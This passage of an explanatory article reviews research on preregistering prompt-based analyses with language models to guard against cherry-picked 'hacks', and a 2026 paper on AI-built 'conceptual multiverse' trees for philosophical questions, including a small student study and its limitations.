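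Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were AI-generated. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days had fewer calories, using 100 pairs of food diaries. The second day was lower in about half the pairs. They counted a "hack" if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models.

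| Task | Combinations that gave a hack | Hacks that failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 of 197 (12%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 of 184 (24%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |

They also preregistered a test of their own. Seven hacks worked on the last model released before registration, but six of them failed on the first model released afterwards. A further test used food diaries with real differences built in. The next model detected these differences about as often as a repeat with the same model did. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

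For the food diaries, 27% of hacks carried over to the next model, but 24% of all combinations gave a hack, so a combination that worked on one model was hardly more likely than any other to work on the next. Most of these hacks were probably luck, since 100 coin tosses give at least 53 heads 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues say a significant result would require 59%, and only two of the 184 combinations reached that. For peer reviews, 26% of hacks carried over, compared with an overall rate of 12%, so some of those prompts did affect more than one model. The method protects well against lucky results but less well against a prompt that biases many models in the same way.

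Someone could also register many plans in private and publish the one that works. If each hack independently has a 25% chance of carrying over, five secret plans give a 1 − 0.75^5 = 76% chance of at least one success. Thomas and colleagues point out that one registry blocks near-duplicate plans and another makes plans public after a delay. Waiting for better models would not remove the need to commit in advance, because four of the six models released after the team's registration could still be hacked in some way.

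The method replaces only part of a multiverse report. It reduces the chance that the result was cherry-picked, but it gives just one estimate, so it can't show whether the result is fragile. It also doesn't help with an ordinary regression on existing figures, since any model would calculate the same 10% fall in the factory's incidents from 2020 to 2025.

### A multiverse for questions without data

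Many people ask chatbots questions that no dataset can settle, and the answers still depend on choices the user doesn't see. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Should we fear death?" A chatbot may instead answer the easier question of whether fearing death is useful, without telling the user. A *conceptual multiverse* lays out such choices as a tree. The user first chooses how to approach the question, then what to assume about death, and so on until they reach an answer. They can go back and change any choice, or start from an answer and trace the choices behind it.

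AI agents build, check and repair the tree. They check, for example, whether the options at each step are distinct, whether a reasonable option is missing, and whether an option contradicts an earlier choice. Ye and colleagues developed the checks with a philosophy professor, an AI alignment researcher and a poet. The checks matched the expert's judgement 91% of the time on test cases not used to develop them. The trees for philosophical questions averaged 60 choices and 140 answers.

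In a study with 15 students, five wrote a short philosophical essay with ChatGPT's help and revised it after exploring a tree. One reversed their answer, two changed a definition or conclusion, one reorganised the argument, and one added open questions. Some liked seeing where the answers diverged, but one called the tree "overwhelming" and another worried about losing the original question. Everyone used ChatGPT first, so some changes may have come from spending more time on the question.

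A tree like this can't replace a statistical multiverse, because no calculation connects a choice to its answer. A language model writes both, and the checks only test whether the connection seems reasonable. The interface also shows how common each position is among the remaining answers, which could encourage the illusion of probability. For example, 100 of 140 answers might support fearing death only because the agents wrote more branches on that side.

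The approach might be more useful before a statistical analysis begins. "Has the factory become safer?" could refer to the number of incidents, their severity, or the rate per hour worked. If the factory's manager and union had to choose one of these meanings before seeing the data, they could at least draw up a grid of analyses that all address the same question.
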